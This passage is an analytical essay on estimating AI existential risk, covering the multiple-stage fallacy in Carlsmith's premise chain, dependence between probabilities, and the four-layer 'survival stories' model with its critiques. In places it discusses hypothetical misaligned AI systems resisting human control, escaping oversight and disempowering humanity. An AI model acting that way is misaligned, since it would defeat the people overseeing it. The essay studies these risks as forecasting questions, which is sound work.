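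Other parts of the argument are unrelated to dependence. A listed stage may turn out to be unnecessary, as when Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention. A sceptic may be tempted to list more stages than the claim needs. People also tend to avoid probabilities near 0 or 100%, which matters more as the list gets longer. Suppose a claim with a true probability of 90% is split into six equally likely steps. Each step then needs a probability of 98.3%. A forecaster who gives each step only 90%, to avoid overconfidence, will arrive at 53%, or at 28% with twelve steps.

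The chain rule is still correct, but Yudkowsky advises against this whole style of reasoning, which he calls "a doomed methodology", because he doubts that people can supply the right inputs.

### Carlsmith's replies

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith lists most of this argument as a worry about his own method. His main reply is that a forecaster who goes straight to the conclusion, or uses very few premises, may not notice how many separate things the conclusion requires. He adds that a bias in one method of estimation doesn't show that another method is better.

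A forecaster who joined the online discussion of his report made a similar point from experience. People who predict wars and other political events tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen, and splitting the path into steps is useful to them because it usually corrects their estimates downwards.

Carlsmith wrote the shorter and positive versions in his appendix partly to combat such biases. But he deliberately made his probabilities consistent across the versions, so we can't tell from their agreement whether the six-premise format had lowered his estimate. He found the cross-check somewhat helpful but didn't think it did much to prevent bias, especially as he was used to thinking in terms of six premises. His central estimate also moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had recently been thinking about, so a moderate effect of the format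 could go unnoticed.

The drop in Soares's estimate from 77% with three premises to 69% with six is a little more informative. Yudkowsky would predict such a drop, but Soares already believed the fallacy was real.

In the same online discussion, Carlsmith expected people who reject his 5% to disagree with him about the premises, rather than accept his individual probabilities and object only to multiplying them. The reviewers' answers mostly support this, since their products differ enormously even though they used the same premises. The multi-stage format could still have lowered everyone's answer.

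### Correlations among the reviewers

One online analysis uses the reviewers' numbers as evidence for the fallacy. The analyst converted each probability into a logit, the logarithm of its odds, which spreads out values near 0 and 100%. For each of the 15 pairs of premises, he then calculated whether reviewers who gave a higher figure for one tended to give a higher figure for the other. The correlation was positive for 13 pairs. If each sign were an independent coin toss, 13 or more would be positive only 0.4% of the time.

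The analyst concedes that this test is invalid because the correlations aren't independent. A single reviewer who is pessimistic about everything pushes all 15 up. In a footnote, the analyst also asks whether he would have included the result if it had gone against him.

The data are also incomplete. The analyst left out an anonymous reviewer who gave no figure for premise 3. The published summary gives only three figures for Soares, two of which cover several premises at once, so the analyst spread them evenly, giving Soares 97.5% for premises 2 and 3 and 98.3% for each of the last three. Repeating the calculation with these invented numbers reproduces the 13 positive correlations, but without Soares there are only 10, and coin tosses would produce 10 or more about 15% of the time. The three pairs that change sign all involve premise 6.

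Some of the correlations are strong even without David Thorstad's estimates. The highest is between premise 3, that alignment is hard, and premise 5, that power-seeking grows until it disempowers everyone. It is 0.91 across ten reviewers, and still 0.68 without Thorstad, whose very low figures for both premises strongly influence it.

But these correlations are across people, so they don't measure dependence between the events or show that any reviewer updated too little. Each figure for premise 5 was already conditional on premise 3 being true. Kokotajlo, at 95%, and Ben Garfinkel, at 30%, could both have accounted for that condition correctly, given what each believes about AI.

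The analyst also suggests why the answers go together. Somebody who expects sudden jumps in many fields may think both that alignment is hard and that a misaligned system would take over quickly. If a forecaster who expects gradual change has to imagine that alignment turned out to be hard, they should also become less sure that change is gradual, and so raise their probability for premise 5. The analyst thinks people usually adjust the premise without changing their general outlook.

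He also points out that forecasters often write such chains because somebody else disagrees with them. If the early premises come true when the forecaster expected them not to, the other person has predicted better. The forecaster should then trust that person more about the remaining premises, even without knowing why they were right. He backs this up with a theorem about an idealised reasoner. As a simple process keeps producing statements that turn out to be true, the reasoner's probability for the next one approaches 100%. But the theorem is about an endless list of statements, and gives no figure for six premises.

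### What disagreement does to an average

Suppose one reviewer gives 90% at all six stages and another gives 30%. Their products are 53% and 0.07%, with a mean of 27%. If an analyst instead averages their answers at each stage before multiplying, every stage gets 60% and the product is 4.7%.

Both calculations use the same twelve numbers. To see why their results differ, suppose a forecaster is certain that one of the two reviewers is right but has no idea which. This forecaster initially gives the first stage 60%. The pessimist considers that stage three times as likely as the optimist does, so if it comes true, the forecaster's trust in the pessimist rises from 50% to 75%. The forecaster should then give the second stage 75%. Updating in the same way after each stage gives probabilities of 60%, 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90% for the six stages, which multiply to 27%. A forecaster who entered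 60% every time would be making the error that Yudkowsky describes, and would understate the risk by a factor of nearly six.

The gap is smaller for the real reviewers but still large. Ten of them gave figures for all six premises, counting Soares's off-the-cuff set.

| | Mean of the reviewers' products | Product of the mean answers |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 17% | 7.6% |
| Without Soares | 11% | 5.6% |

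Averaging the products gives the most pessimistic people most of the influence. Soares's and Kokotajlo's figures account for two-thirds of the 17% average, so the average is no more reliable than those figures.

### Supposing compared with learning

A test of whether people update too little when they suppose something is true has to compare their answers with those of people who have learned that it is true. *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) reports three experiments that made this comparison with Princeton undergraduates.

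The experiment closest to a premise chain used the 1992 US presidential election. Sixty students, in three groups of 20, estimated Bill Clinton's chances in a series of swing states. One group watched the experimenter look up whether Clinton had won or lost one swing state, then estimated the probability of the same result in another. A second group only supposed the result in the first state before estimating. A control group heard nothing about another state.

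The group that learned the result gave an average of 64%, the group that supposed it gave 53%, and the control group gave 51%. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, so supposing a result had no detectable effect on these students' estimates for the next state. The two states actually went the same way in 60% of the pairs, so the students who learned the result were a little too high on average and those who supposed it were too low. By the experiment's measure of accuracy, the students who supposed the result did about as well as someone who answers 50% every time.

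If a forecaster started a six-step chain at 51% and then made this error at each of the other five steps, using 53% where 64% was right, the product would be 2.1% instead of 5.5%.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the students may have been unable to imagine what they would think if they really believed the supposition. They ask the reader to imagine hearing that lions are roaming the neighbourhood and then to say how likely other things would seem.

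The two other experiments support Yudkowsky's claim less clearly. Each involved 40 students and five decks of 20 cards, with an animal and a coloured square on every card. After a quick look through a deck, some students saw one half of a card and estimated what was on the other half, while others made the estimate after only supposing what the first half showed. The students who were supposing made larger errors, averaging 16 percentage points against 9 in one experiment and 21 against 13 in the other. But they weren't consistently too cautious, since their answers were further from 50% than the other group's in one experiment and closer in the other.

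People do not always update too little, either. Daniel Benjamin reviewed the evidence on errors in probabilistic reasoning and drew lessons about when people update too much as well as when they update too little.

### Evidence that points the other way

Psychologists have known for decades that people overestimate the chance of several things all happening. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) had people choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. Their choices suggested that people judge a series by the probability of its individual parts, and so overrate the chance that every event happens and underrate the chance that at least one does. Someone with this bias might prefer betting on seven red draws in a row, with replacement, from an urn that is 90% red to betting on a fair coin, even though the seven draws succeed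 only 48% of the time.

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, explain this as anchoring. People start from the probability of one part and don't adjust it enough for the number of parts. They therefore put too much confidence in plans that need many steps to go well, and underestimate the risk that a system will break down when the failure of any component is enough to cause it.

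The best-known error of this kind is the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. This is wrong however the events depend on each other. Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, note that the error appears in 80% or more of judgements about some events but is very rare for others. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, varied whether the events were repeated or unique and whether one caused another, and concluded that people use different strategies in different situations.

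Researchers have also found that people's direct estimates for a pair of attributes tend to be higher than the product of their separate estimates. But multiplying the separate estimates assumes that the attributes are independent, and a higher direct estimate may be reasonable if people think the attributes go together. Bar-Hillel's gambles are stronger evidence of a bias because this explanation is less plausible for repeated chance events.

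Most of this research concerns judgements of a whole combination. In a premise chain, the forecaster judges the parts, and their probabilities are then multiplied. So the experiments don't refute Yudkowsky. They support Carlsmith's reply that a direct estimate can be too high because the forecaster overlooks how much the conclusion requires. Yudkowsky and Carlsmith could both be right about the same question, with the true probability somewhere between the product and the direct estimate. Overestimating the combination could also help explain why the superforecasters' direct estimate for Carlsmith's chain was higher than the product of their medians.

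According to support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, people give an event a higher probability when its description spells out the different ways it could happen. For example, the probabilities people give for death from heart disease, cancer and other natural causes tend to add up to more than the probability they give for "death from natural causes".

Each of Carlsmith's six premises is also a way to be safe if it turns out to be false. If support theory applies, listing them should therefore make safety seem more likely. Soares's list of requirements for survival spells out ways to fail, so it should push the estimate in the opposite direction. Support theory doesn't determine which list gives the more accurate answer.

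### Asking for dependence directly

A forecaster can express dependence as a correlation instead of a conditional probability. In *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) ran two experiments comparing six methods of asking people about dependence. Asking them to state a correlation directly gave the most accurate answers. People also found it easier than the other methods, and their answers varied less and didn't contradict one another mathematically. Training and experience with the quantities helped somewhat, as did averaging one person's answers from several methods.

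For two factors that either happen or don't, with probabilities p and q, a stated correlation r gives the joint probability:

P(A and B) = pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

For the two safeguards that each fail half the time and share a hidden hard-or-easy state, the correlation between failures is 0.64. The formula gives the chance that both fail as 0.25 + 0.64 × 0.25, or 41%, as before. A forecaster who finds it hard to imagine the first failure could perhaps estimate the correlation instead.

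This works less well when the two probabilities are far apart. If one safeguard fails 90% of the time and the other 10%, the correlation can't be higher than about 0.11, even if the second fails only when the first does. A forecaster who considers that a strong link and answers 0.6 has given an impossible number. The formula also covers only two factors. A chain of six premises has 15 pairs, and even correct figures for every pair wouldn't determine the probability that all six premises are true.

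Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017) reviewed the wider literature in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* and found extensive guidance on how to ask experts about single quantities but very little on how to ask about dependence. Findings on direct and indirect questions often conflict, and there is too little research on framing to support general conclusions.

Their review also mentions biases that can make dependence look stronger than it is, including illusory correlation (seeing a link between unrelated things) and confusion of the inverse (mistaking P(A | B) for P(B | A)). Premise 5 in Carlsmith's chain is the probability that AI systems disempower humanity if they do a trillion dollars of damage, which he puts at 40%. It is nearly certain that they would do that much damage if they disempowered humanity. A forecaster who confused the two probabilities would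 put premise 5 near 100% and get an estimate that is too high.

### When each bias should matter most

Costello and Watts offer an account of the conjunction fallacy that also helps with the multiple-stage fallacy. They suggest that people reason roughly in line with probability theory, but with random noise. In the simplest version, a person judges a probability by counting remembered cases and misreads each case with a small probability d. The average estimate of a true probability p is then

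(1 − 2d) × p + d

This pulls every estimate towards 50%. The table shows the effect when d is 5%, for a claim made of six nearly certain steps and for Carlsmith's chain, assuming his six probabilities are correct.

| | True probability | Whole claim judged directly | Six steps judged and multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps of 98.3% | 90% | 86% | 67% |
| Carlsmith's six premises | 5.1% | 9.6% | 4.7% |

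When the steps are nearly certain, the noise lowers every estimate, the errors accumulate, and the direct estimate is much better. In Carlsmith's chain, the noise raises the estimates for the two premises at 40% and lowers the other four, so most of the error cancels out, while the direct estimate is nearly twice the assumed risk. The value of d is only an illustration, but the pattern means that which method is better depends partly on the probabilities being estimated. Soares thinks most of the steps towards catastrophe are close to certain, and if so, multiplying noisy estimates will understate the risk. If Carlsmith's original figures were about right, splitting the question did little harm and probably prevented a larger error.

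Weak updating is a separate problem, and how large it can be depends on how unlikely the earlier stages were. P(A and B) can't be larger than P(B), so P(B | A) can't be larger than P(B) / P(A). Silver gave Trump a 6.25% chance of getting through four stages, so getting through all four could justify making a later event up to 16 times as likely. Carlsmith gives his first two premises a joint probability of 52%, so learning that both were true could not double the probability of anything else. The first four premises have a joint probability of 13.5%, which raises the limit to about seven times. Weak updating could therefore do the most harm to Carlsmith's estimate at premise 5, where the forecaster has to imagine that people built misaligned systems, deployed them and failed to prevent enormous damage.

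It is hard to know how much of the laboratory evidence applies to forecasts like these. The students answered quick questions about cards and swing states, whereas Carlsmith's reviewers had a long report to read and wrote out their reasons. More time may help people think through a supposition. But supposing that Clinton won Ohio is much easier than supposing that the world has built APS systems and failed to align them. Skill at forecasting single events may not help much, since experts who estimate individual quantities well don't necessarily estimate dependence well.

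A better test would randomly assign forecasters to a direct question, a short chain or a long chain about the same event, and then compare their forecasts with the outcome. It would have to cover many events, including some likely ones, because a method that always gives low answers will look accurate if most of the events don't happen.

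## Layers of safety that must all fail

Carlsmith lists things that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, instead lists the four ways to survive that Grossi comments on. Any one of them would be enough, so a catastrophe requires all four to fail. Soares lists requirements for survival that humanity would have to meet in full, so adding a requirement raises the estimated risk, while adding a way to survive to the list in *AI Survival Stories* lowers it.

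Cappelen and colleagues call their approach a Swiss cheese model, after the psychologist James Reason's image for explaining accidents. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, its weaknesses are holes, and a hazard does harm only if it passes through a hole in every slice. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes holes that open and close at random, so that harm occurs when they happen to line up. But one cause can open several holes at once. For example, a hospital budget cut may leave both the pharmacist who checks prescriptions and the nurse who gives the drugs with too little time.

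People who use the Swiss cheese model don't always agree on what it means. Perneger surveyed professionals in health care quality and safety about the model. The 85 volunteers who said they knew it well agreed with his reading on an average of 15.3 out of 23 statements, when guessing would have produced 11.5. Only a third recognised that a hole could be a latent error, a weakness already present in the system before anyone makes a mistake. Calling something a Swiss cheese model therefore doesn't settle how its layers are related. Cappelen and colleagues address this directly, saying that survival depends both on how reliable each layer is and on whether the holes are independent.

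### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as surviving if, for the next few thousand years, it avoids extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can't make meaningful choices. A future in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of personal freedom still counts as survival. Carlsmith's figures cover a much shorter period and a different outcome, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable.

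The first way to survive is a technical plateau, in which scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this will happen, partly because AI attracts so much talent and money and partly because AI systems at roughly human level could help build better ones. They add that millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and much of the economy could be dangerous even if none were superintelligent. Sceptics reply that larger language models won't learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human-written training data. Cappelen and colleagues think such problems may matter more over decades than over millennia.

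In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful, and the ban lasts. Governments would first have to agree that AI threatens everyone's survival. They would then have to give up its benefits and stop a race in which each developer gains the rewards of success but shares the risk with the whole world. An AI accident might lead to such a ban, but the small accidents that are fairly likely may not persuade anyone, and one large enough to persuade everyone is less likely.

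Alignment means that extremely powerful AI systems exist but have no goal that would lead them to destroy humanity. Indifference to humanity would be enough. But the systems might compete with people for resources or resist human control. Indifference may also be unstable, because if a very intelligent system left Earth to explore space, its developers would try to build another one that they could use.

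Oversight means that people reliably detect and disable any AI system with the goal of destroying humanity. Cappelen and colleagues argue that this would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years, even though it depends on people and devices that sometimes fail. They also expect periods when AI systems gain new abilities faster than safety researchers can respond.

They estimate the chance of each success on the supposition that the earlier layers have failed. If T, C, A and O stand for the four layers in this order, then

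P(doom) = P(T fails) × P(C fails | T fails) × P(A fails | T and C fail) × P(O fails | T, C and A fail)

This avoids counting any future twice. If powerful AI is impossible and humanity also bans it, it makes no difference which layer we credit. Grossi's castaway example comes from their paper, which uses it to make this point. If both companies send boats, the castaway can leave on only one, so the second company matters only if the first sends none.

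Cappelen and colleagues then work through estimates from five imaginary people. The four middle columns give the chance that each layer succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
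| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

The totals are correct, but two calculations in the text are wrong. Cappelen and colleagues describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of success, and they put the resulting risk at roughly 24% to 81%. The upper figure is right (0.95⁴ is 81%), but the lower one should be 32% (0.75⁴). A risk of 24% would require a 30% chance of success at each layer. This error appears in both the preprint and the journal version. Cappelen and colleagues also write that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times likelier than the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between their estimates of the chance of destruction. Their estimates of the chance of survival are 99.99% and 34%, a ratio of about three.

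Neither slip affects the main conclusion, which is that the risk is significant, "at least 5%". Cappelen and colleagues support this with a calculation. If the chance that at least one kind of plateau occurs is no more than 80%, powerful AI has at least a 20% chance of arriving. Keeping the total risk below 5% then requires at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight succeeds. They consider this a strong commitment, though a 50% chance that alignment succeeds and a 50% chance that oversight succeeds if alignment fails would meet it. The requirement is much harder to meet if oversight is less likely to succeed when alignment has failed.

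### Undecided between the optimist and the pessimist

Suppose someone is sure that either the strong optimist or the pessimist is right, finds them equally credible, and knows that both treat the layers as independent. This undecided forecaster gives each layer a 50% marginal probability of failure, the same as the moderate optimist does. But the undecided forecaster's P(doom) should be the average of 65.61% and 0.01%, which is 32.8%, more than five times the moderate optimist's 6.25%.

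The reason is the same as in the earlier example of two safeguards with a hidden common cause. Each failure is evidence that the pessimist is right, so it raises the chance that the next layer will fail too.

| Layer | Chance that the pessimist is right, given the earlier failures | Chance that this layer also fails | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 82% | 41% |
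| Alignment | 98.8% | 89% | 36.5% |
| Oversight | 99.9% | 90% | 32.8% |

Cappelen and colleagues compare their four layers to four coins, each with its own bias, which humanity tosses one after another until one lands heads. The comparison works if the forecaster knows the biases. If all four coins came from the same mint and nobody knows how that mint weights its coins, tails on the first toss is evidence about how the other three are weighted.

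As with two safeguards, the correction is small when the two views are close. If the success rates were 60% and 40% instead of 90% and 10%, the undecided forecaster's answer would be 7.8%, not much above 6.25%. With 70% and 30%, it would be 12.4%.

The correction matters even for a forecaster who strongly favours the optimist. Someone who gives the strong optimist a 90% chance of being right and the pessimist 10% has a marginal probability of failure of 18% for each layer. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.1%. The correct figure is 6.6%, over 60 times as much, and almost all of it comes from the small chance that the pessimist is right. In this example, the risk is at least 5% unless the forecaster gives the pessimist less than a 7.6% chance of being right.

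Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a safety technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that shares its weaknesses with the rest, and the same numbers illustrate why. If the undecided forecaster added a fifth layer like the existing four, which each fail half the time on average, the risk would fall from 32.8% to 29.5%. Adding instead a layer that fails 60% of the time, but independently of everything else, would lower the risk to 19.7%.

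### How separate the four challenges are

The example assumes that one hidden condition affects all four layers equally. That is a strong assumption, because a limit on what computers can do has little in common with a treaty between governments. Cappelen and colleagues claim that the challenges facing each survival story are "structurally independent" of those facing the others, but they later write that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap to some extent. Fallible people and devices make both hard to guarantee, and AI systems in conflict with humanity would be harder to control.

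The two statements may be compatible if the first means only that a reader could answer one challenge without answering the rest. But that would not make the layers statistically independent. Competition to build more powerful AI comes up in the paper's discussion of all four layers. It brings in money and talent, which make a technical plateau less likely, and it gives each developer a reason to resist a ban. It also leads developers to replace harmlessly indifferent systems with more useful ones, and to keep advancing AI beyond what they can safely oversee. A forecaster who learned that competition was fiercer than expected should lower their estimate of every layer's chance of success.

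Dung and Mai describe a similar weakness shared by technical safety methods. Their term "safety tax" refers to what developers must give up to make an AI system safe, which is often some performance. If developers are unwilling or unable to give this up, several methods could fail together. Other weaknesses are specific to one method. For example, training AI systems through debates in front of a human judge relies on truth being easier to argue for than falsehood. If it isn't, other methods may still work.

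Success in one layer can also make another more likely to fail. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody stops further development, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Losing the city might have led to a ban, so in this scenario success in overseeing early systems makes a cultural plateau less likely. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one avoids real harm and may hardly change the chance of a ban. They suggest preparing to use any accident that occurs to argue for a ban.

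Efforts at oversight could also make alignment less likely. Cappelen and colleagues think that human attempts to control AI systems give those systems a reason for conflict, and that treating them as partners might lead to a more peaceful outcome.

Links like these create negative dependence. It isn't clear how strong they are compared with the links that make failures cluster, but each joins only two layers, while competition affects all four. That is some reason to expect positive dependence overall.

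Within the oversight layer, dependence between years has the opposite effect and lowers the total risk. Oversight has to succeed every year, and a single failure may be enough for catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues note that small risks accumulate over time unless they are perfectly correlated. An independent risk of 0.1% a year gives a 63% chance of at least one failure over a thousand years. If the annual risk is instead equally likely to be 0.2% or zero, and stays the same every year, the average is still 0.1% but the chance of at least one failure falls to 43%. Their argument against lasting oversight is therefore weaker if good oversight in one century is evidence of good oversight in the next.

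### Alignment as a means of oversight

Grossi corrects the moderate optimist's estimate from 6.25% to 9.375% by treating alignment as one of the main ways to oversee AI. He assumes that AI-based oversight works if and only if AI is aligned, and that AI-based methods and other methods each account for half of oversight's 50% chance of success.

These assumptions contradict one another. If aligned AI guarantees that AI-based oversight works, oversight must be at least as likely to succeed as alignment. But in this example alignment has a 50% chance of success, and Grossi gives oversight 25%.

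The contradiction can be removed in several ways, which give very different values of P(doom). If the guarantee holds and oversight as a whole has a 50% chance of success, AI-based methods must account for all of that chance. Oversight would then always fail when alignment fails, and P(doom) would be 12.5%. If the guarantee and the even split both hold, oversight as a whole must have a 100% chance of success, and P(doom) would be zero.

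Weakening the guarantee is more reasonable. Suppose that aligned AI makes AI-based oversight work only half the time, and that the other methods have a 25% chance whether or not AI is aligned. Oversight then succeeds 75% of the time if alignment succeeds and 25% of the time if it fails, for an average of 50%. AI-based methods account for half of the successes, as Grossi wanted, and the total is again 9.375%. His figure is therefore possible only if he gives up the claim that alignment ensures oversight.

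Grossi reaches a higher figure, 10.4%, by treating a successful ban on AI research as a third means of oversight. He divides the 50% chance of oversight equally among the three kinds of method, so oversight has only a one-in-six chance once both the ban and alignment have failed. The same problem is worse here, because once the technical plateau has failed, there is a 75% chance that either the ban or alignment succeeds (50% for the ban, plus half of the remaining 50%). If either would guarantee oversight, oversight must have at least a 75% chance, but Grossi still gives it 50%.

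His answers also depend on how he divides up the methods. Someone could split the methods that don't use AI into four kinds and give each of the five resulting categories an equal share. Oversight would then have a 40% chance of success after alignment failed, and P(doom) would be 7.5%, even though only the number of categories had changed.

Even so, Grossi is right that the failure of alignment should usually lower confidence in oversight. That case became stronger when Cappelen and colleagues, in a later response, widened their definition of oversight to include scalable oversight, in which developers use trusted AI systems to check more capable ones. How much confidence should fall depends on whether alignment fails for every system or only for the most powerful. If developers can align weaker systems, some AI-based oversight might still work, contrary to Grossi's assumption.

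A link between alignment and oversight can at most double the moderate optimist's estimate. If each of the first three layers has a 50% chance of failing, given that the layers before it failed, P(doom) can't exceed 12.5% even if oversight is then certain to fail. Reaching the undecided forecaster's 32.8% requires a common cause that also affects the earlier layers.

### When an attempt at one layer fails

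Grossi also argues, independently of these numbers, that a failed attempt at one layer may weaken the others. Suppose an AI accident creates support for a ban and research loses its funding, but a powerful AI system emerges anyway, mainly by improving itself. People would then understand it less well than if research had continued, and their methods of oversight would be out of date. The system might also learn from records that humans had tried to prevent its existence, and treat humans as a threat.

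Grossi compares this with nuclear power. He suggests that cutbacks after major accidents delayed safer designs and left the world using older reactors, but he offers no evidence about how large the effect was. A failed ban might also do some good. AI develops more slowly in his scenario, which could give safety researchers more time if they still had funding. Cappelen and colleagues mention that restrictions on powerful computer chips might allow relatively safe AI research to continue.

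The four-layer model can represent this effect in a forecast, although Grossi says that it doesn't really do so. The probability that oversight fails after a cultural plateau has failed is an average over futures in which nobody tried a ban and futures in which a ban was tried and collapsed. If oversight fails 50% of the time without an attempt and 70% of the time after a collapsed ban, and a third of plateau failures follow an attempt, the average is about 57%.

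A single average is a poor guide for someone deciding whether to support a ban. Suppose that, once powerful AI is possible, alignment and oversight both fail 40% of the time if nobody tries a ban and 50% of the time after a ban collapses. Trying a ban then reduces the risk only if the ban has more than a 20% chance of lasting. With a 30% chance, the total risk falls from 40% to 35%, and with a 10% chance, it rises to 45%. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the chance of doom given a particular safety strategy may be more useful for decisions than the overall chance.

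### Ways to survive that are missing from the list

The model can also overstate the risk if humanity could survive in some way that the four layers don't cover. Leonard Dung makes this objection in a reply in the same journal. His main example is a world with many superhumanly intelligent AI systems, some or all of them misaligned and beyond human control, in which no single system can take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues had counted such a stalemate, in a brief remark, as a special case of oversight. Dung finds this unconvincing because people in his example don't detect or disable anything.

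In their published response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree to add this as a fifth survival story. They also sketch a simple model in which many superintelligent systems are safer than one. If there is only one, humanity survives only if that system is aligned. If there are many, the share that are aligned matches the chance that any one of them is, and the aligned systems could bargain for a similar share of the world's resources on humanity's behalf. They point out that the systems might fight instead of bargaining, that misaligned systems might be able to destroy humanity easily anyway, and that aligned systems might be less capable.

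The simple model also assumes that some systems turn out aligned and others don't. If each system has an independent 60% chance of being aligned, about 60% of a large population will be. But if all the systems share the same training methods and therefore the same flaws, there may be a 60% chance that all are aligned and a 40% chance that none are. Many systems would then give no more protection through bargaining than one. Dung's stalemate could still save humanity, but only if the misaligned systems failed to coordinate.

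Dung argues that adding a layer for "any other way to survive" doesn't solve the problem of missing stories, because nobody can estimate the chance of a collection of scenarios without some idea of what is in it. Grossi shows how much the estimate could vary with what the layer contains. Giving the extra layer a 50% chance of success halves the moderate optimist's estimate to 3.125%. If the layer contained four separate ways to survive, each with a 50% chance, the estimate would fall to 0.39%. Grossi adds that nobody knows how the unknown ways to survive would interact with one another or with the listed layers.

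For both figures, Grossi assumes that an unknown way to survive still has a 50% chance of working after the other four have failed. By that point AI is extremely powerful, has goals that threaten humanity, and has escaped effective oversight. If the same condition that defeated the listed layers also affects the unlisted one, its chance of success could be much lower. For the undecided forecaster, a fifth layer like the others lowers the risk by about a tenth, to 29.5%. Positive dependence therefore makes missing stories less important, though one that was independent of the other four could still lower the risk substantially.

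Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that it overstates the risk by much. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for not coming, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The friend might have some other reason, they argue, but that would be unusual. This comparison is weaker than it looks because people know from experience why guests miss parties, whereas nobody has experience of how a civilisation survives extremely powerful AI, let alone over thousands of years.

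The estimate is an upper bound only if the conditional probabilities are right. The undecided forecaster who enters 50% for every layer gets 6.25%, although their own beliefs imply 32.8%. Overlooking a shared cause of failure makes an estimate too low, and this error can easily be larger than the overestimate that comes from leaving out ways to survive.

Dung recommends combining this method with arguments like Carlsmith's, which give a lower bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong. This test requires the same person to estimate both bounds for the same outcome and period. Carlsmith's 5% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% come from different people and cover different outcomes and periods, so they don't form a narrow range.

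## Simulations with uncertain inputs

The estimates so far give each factor a single probability. But a forecaster who puts a premise at 60% may think 30% or 90% almost as reasonable, and a Monte Carlo simulation carries that uncertainty through to the overall probability. The forecaster replaces each number with a distribution, which is a set of possible values and how likely each one is. A program then runs several thousand rounds, and in each one it draws a value for every premise and multiplies the values together. People often call each round a simulated world.

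### What linked draws change

In the earlier simulation example, two inputs were each equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and linking the draws raised the average product from 25% to 41%. Linking the draws affects other summaries of the same simulated worlds differently.

| | Drawn separately | Drawn together |
|---|---|---|
| Possible products | 1%, 9% (half the time) or 81% | 1% or 81% |
| Arithmetic mean | 25% | 41% |
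| Geometric mean | 9% | 9% |
| Worlds below 10% | 75% | 50% |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, and for two inputs X and Y it follows a simple rule:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

E stands for the arithmetic mean. The last term, the covariance, is the average product of the two inputs' differences from their own means. It is zero with separate draws. With a shared draw, it equals the variance of a single input, the same 16 points that the hidden hard-or-easy state added.

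The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, and taking it amounts to averaging their logarithms. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the average of a sum doesn't depend on how its terms are related. The geometric mean is therefore 9% however strongly the draws are linked, so reporting only that number hides the effect of dependence.

With six such inputs instead of two, 89% of worlds have a risk below 3% if each input is drawn separately, but only 50% do if all six share one draw. Sharing the draw also raises the arithmetic mean risk from under 2% to 27%.

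### 'Dissolving' AI Risk

The best-known simulation of this kind for AI risk is in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay a health economist wrote for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. The Future Fund estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if advanced AI is invented, and said an estimate of 3% would greatly change its plans.

The essay adapts Carlsmith's premises. It assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has been invented, sets no deadline, and adds a premise to exclude catastrophes that people deliberately use AI to cause. To get the distributions, the author surveyed readers of three online forums where AI risk is a common topic. Of the 42 people who answered, 14 called themselves at least marginally expert. Their average answers to the six questions were 97%, 73%, 63%, 85%, 57% and 87%, which multiply to 18.7%. Their average direct estimate of the overall risk was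 23%.

The author then ran 5,000 rounds of a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to study the apparent absence of alien civilisations. In each round, the program picks one respondent's answer to each question independently of its other picks, even though each answer is a conditional probability. A simulated world might therefore combine an optimist's view of alignment with a pessimist's view of everything else.

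The main result is a geometric mean risk of 1.6%. About a third of the simulated worlds have a risk below 1%, about half are below 3%, and 7.6% are above 35%. The author concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world, and explains the result by noting that a single low draw can make the whole product low. Four draws of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1%, and even a sixth draw of 100% can't raise that.

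That is true of a single world, but it doesn't explain the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%. When the factors are drawn independently, the arithmetic mean of their products equals the product of their arithmetic means, however wide the distributions are. The author confirmed this when a commenter asked. Multiplying the arithmetic means of the answers gives 9.74%, and the arithmetic mean of the 5,000 simulated worlds is 9.65%.

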